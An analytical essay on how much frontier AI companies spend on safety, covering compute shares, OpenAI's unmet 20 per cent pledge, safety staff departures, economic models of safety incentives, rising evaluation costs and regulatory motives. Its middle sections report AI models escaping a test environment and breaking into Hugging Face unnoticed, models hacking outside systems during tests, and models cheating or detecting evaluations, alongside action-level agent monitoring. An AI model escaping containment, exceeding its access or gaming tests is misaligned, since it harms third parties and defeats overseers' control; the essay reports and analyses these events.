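The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in one week of July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for research driven by AI. These are shares of two different totals, although Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives them as a range of 6 to 12 per cent. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. But the figures are Anthropic's own measurements, and a single week of data can't show whether the share is rising.

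These percentages are hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). That includes the cost of running Claude for customers. If a third of the total went on research and development, which is a guess, 6 per cent of that third would be about $180 million in six months, or 2 per cent of the whole computing bill.

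Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. But Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for chips and skilled researchers as well as money.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Anthropic grew from roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), to about 5,300 by the end of September 2026. If its safety teams had grown by half over the same period, their share of the staff would still have fallen.

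Counts of published papers cover a longer period than the spending figures, though they don't measure money. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified papers from five large AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. They found 383 on safety and reliability, or 15 or 18 per cent of the companies' output, depending on whether the published total already includes those papers. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave and testing them before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion or medical errors.

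Companies also decide what counts as safety spending. In *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings*, Olson complains that Anthropic's concern for its chatbot's wellbeing distracts it from investing in cybersecurity, but a single safety total could include spending on both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track their research spending and how their researchers use their time. Outsiders could learn more from such figures if every company used the same definitions.

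### The 20 per cent that did not arrive

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20 per cent. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

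Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. He had a grievance, but he also knew what resources his team had received.

The pledge was weaker than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 to safety, and then doubles its total every year. After three years, keeping the promise in full would take only 2.5 per cent of the total.

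OpenAI's safety team had none of the advantages of the agency in Niskanen's model. Management controlled the chips, could see what the team used, and had other teams that would use the same chips to build products. The safety team had no customers, no law required its work, and its leaders could do little except resign.

Resignations may put some pressure on a company, since safety researchers can move to a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded a safety research team at OpenAI, later joined him there. But Anthropic has lost people too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team. He left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

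### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's staff had not directed them and did not notice for several days (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment more than the models (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). If they are right, OpenAI had neglected ordinary security. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to develop defences, but by late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed.

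In August OpenAI paused some of its training and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Constantin connects the rewrite to Astra, a new model that was close to a critical level of hacking ability (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026).

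This 20 per cent is separate from the 2023 pledge, which was for research, and it does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of its computing power on safety. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power that certain training runs need, and those runs use a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring adds 2 per cent to the total.

The cost of monitoring is likely to grow even if no one asks for a larger budget, because it depends on how much the models do. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were working at a time in August, and a monitor checked each action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and around 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers. The low block rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block, the same ambiguity as a year without attacks.

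Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations after its models broke into outside systems during tests, though it saw no need to pause training in August. On August 31 it resumed the evaluations and said it was "seconding" 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Those engineers are about 3 per cent of its staff.

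Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic later postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators that would get deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a loss of control.

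| Response | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in training | Over after a few weeks |
| Anthropic's pause in cybersecurity evaluations | Over since August 31 |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic's 150 seconded engineers | Unclear whether they have returned |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 others | Announced, with no known end date |
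| OpenAI's extra monitoring | Probably lasting, with a cost that depends on use |
| Anthropic's restricted computing clusters | Probably lasting |
| OpenAI's access for four evaluators | First phase, with longer placements planned |

The pauses were temporary, but the new equipment and monitoring are more likely to last. The staff transfers are the hardest to judge, because a company can return people to their old teams without announcing it. If Anthropic repeated its July measurement every year, outsiders could see whether the share of its computing power used for safety had risen. The first measurement may already include some of the company's response to the summer's incidents, so there is no reliable figure from before them.

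A budget also leaves out revenue lost to delays. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced revenue by only 1 per cent over that period, the company would lose about $78 million, slightly more than the $75 million cost of paying 150 engineers $500,000 each for a year.

### Who pays when a model goes wrong

A company may invest in safety because accidents are expensive. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this incentive in a supply chain where one developer provides an AI system to several competing firms. For example, if a travel agency uses the system to run a chatbot and the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses business or pays a penalty. The developer loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer system.

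Each agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b ÷ s^β

Here s is the amount of safety training behind the agency's chatbot, counting the agency's own training and the useful part of the developer's. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much poor training adds to that cost, and β measures how quickly training helps. The formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions for security breaches.

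Take β = 1. If A is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and λ is the price of a unit of training, the agency chooses

s = √(bA ÷ λ)

An agency that makes its training safer has fewer accidents, and its lower costs let it take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains less than the agency does, because the customers only move between agencies. Competition therefore makes agencies invest more in safer training than would maximize their combined profits.

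But competition also shrinks each agency's sales, so each has less profit to protect. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies that sell fairly similar trips (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and still pay for some of the training themselves. It sets the level that two competing agencies choose at 100.

| Number of agencies | Level each one chooses | Best for the industry's profits | Best for profits and customers together |
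|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

As more agencies enter the market, each chatbot gets less safety training, even though the agencies exceed the industry's best level by a wider margin. The last column includes what customers gain from buying trips but not the harm they suffer in accidents. With that harm included, even ten agencies might be investing too little.

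The developer may skip training that would benefit the industry as a whole because it captures only part of the savings. Suppose extra training would cost it £6 million and save ten agencies £1 million each. If it bargains with each agency separately and captures half the saving, it would earn only £5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry would gain £4 million. The agencies would be willing to pay the missing £1 million together, but separate bargaining gives them no way to do so.

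Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one developer. Both omissions matter for these companies. Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that harmed it, so no access fee reflected the danger to it. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a developer with rivals can lose customers, investors and researchers while it waits. She cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also says that OpenAI released Astra even though testers could not tell whether it was safe. Her podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety, but anyone can check the clause in the framework.

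### Incidents and donations

Some people who want more safety work think a few alarming incidents increase it more than donations do. They argue that a company does as much safety work as its commercial interests require, so if donors pay for work it would have done anyway, it does less itself. An incident, they argue, changes how much safety the company wants. In Tsoy's formulas, similarly to the donation case, when the developer contributes more useful training, each agency cuts its own by an equal amount until it does none.

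The sums fit this argument. If the 150 engineers cost $75 million a year, a year of their work in response to one summer's events would cost the company about as much as the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months. If the engineers return to their previous work after three months, the response would cost about $19 million.

The timing is hard to interpret because the models were also becoming more dangerous. By April, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the later delay in training. OpenAI linked its agreements with evaluators to a White House accord it had signed, so some of the pressure was political.

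Donations also funded some of the work that the companies later used. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and is now examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI could not have called in METR if donors had waited for an incident before funding it. The argument against donating is therefore strongest for routine work that a developer would soon do itself, and weak for outside testing or research with no commercial use.

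Small incidents frighten companies into spending more, but that doesn't make preventing them harmful. Nobody can ensure that the next failure will be large enough to change a budget but small enough to do no serious damage.

### Why tests cost more

Evaluators say testing has become much more expensive. This could be because the tests have become harder or because the organisations running them have grown. There appears to be no public data on the cost per test over time that would settle which explanation is right, and most of the evidence comes from people who would receive the extra money.

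Their explanation is still plausible. When every leading model scores 95 per cent on a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell the models apart and have to build a harder one. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that such scores might also mean companies had trained their models on the test. Models also increasingly cheat or detect that they are being tested, so evaluators need less obvious methods.

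Computing has also become more expensive, so even an old test can cost more to run. Suppose a test has 100 tasks that each use £200 of computing, for a total of £20,000. If each task in a new version needs ten times as much computing, and computing prices rise by half, the total becomes £300,000 even if the evaluator hires no one.

The incidents also added costs. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to monitor the models continuously. Cheaper testing can put strangers at risk. When the head of EquiStamp explained how much unpublished software flaws for a hacking test would cost, one frontier developer suggested letting its model look for new ones on the open internet.

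Organisational growth may still explain part of the increase, especially where donations arrive faster than organisations can hire qualified staff. A sponsor could check by asking the evaluator to list computing and staff costs separately and to estimate what last year's test would cost to run today. If that test has become much more expensive while computing prices have hardly changed, the evaluator should have to explain why.

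### Safety as a way to win rules

Developers might also use safety to obtain regulation that suits them, as Sacks alleges of Anthropic. A law that made every developer spend £50 million a year on tests and secure computing would cost a company with sales of £10 billion 0.5 per cent of its revenue, but a company with sales of £100 million half of its revenue. The larger company might support the law even if the tests did nothing.

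Some of the evidence fits the accusation. Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators placed inside companies, with regulators able to block releases and even internal training. Anthropic has already paid for some of these measures, and a law would make its rivals pay for them too. Its reputation for safety also helps it stand out from competitors. The pattern that Strauss and colleagues found suggests that companies also serve their own interests by studying the dangers they can fix before release and neglecting the harms their products cause afterwards. Rules based on the companies' own research could leave out those harms too.

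But Amodei also proposes limits on self-improving AI systems, which the prospectus describes as central to Anthropic's business, according to thezvi. A company looking for easy protection would more likely propose rules that didn't restrict its own plans. A limit could still favour whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

The dispute over open models is a clearer test. Banning them would remove some of the large developers' cheapest competitors. Those developers had an obvious argument for a ban after the attack on Hugging Face, since users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open models. Yet OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban them. Both signed after the letter was first published, perhaps because refusing would have looked bad. Anthropic did not sign, which is consistent with the accusation but also with a sincere fear of what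 people might do with such models.

A sincere company would also want a law that bound its rivals, so supporting regulation is not in itself evidence of bad faith. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will not slow AI development on its own. Its six-week delay is a small exception, though Amodei called it substantial in an industry where leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In Tsoy's model, strict safety standards reduce profits for everyone in the supply chain, so a developer that asks for them is giving up some profit. The main model includes only one developer, however, so it can't show what that developer would gain if the standards drove a competitor out of business.
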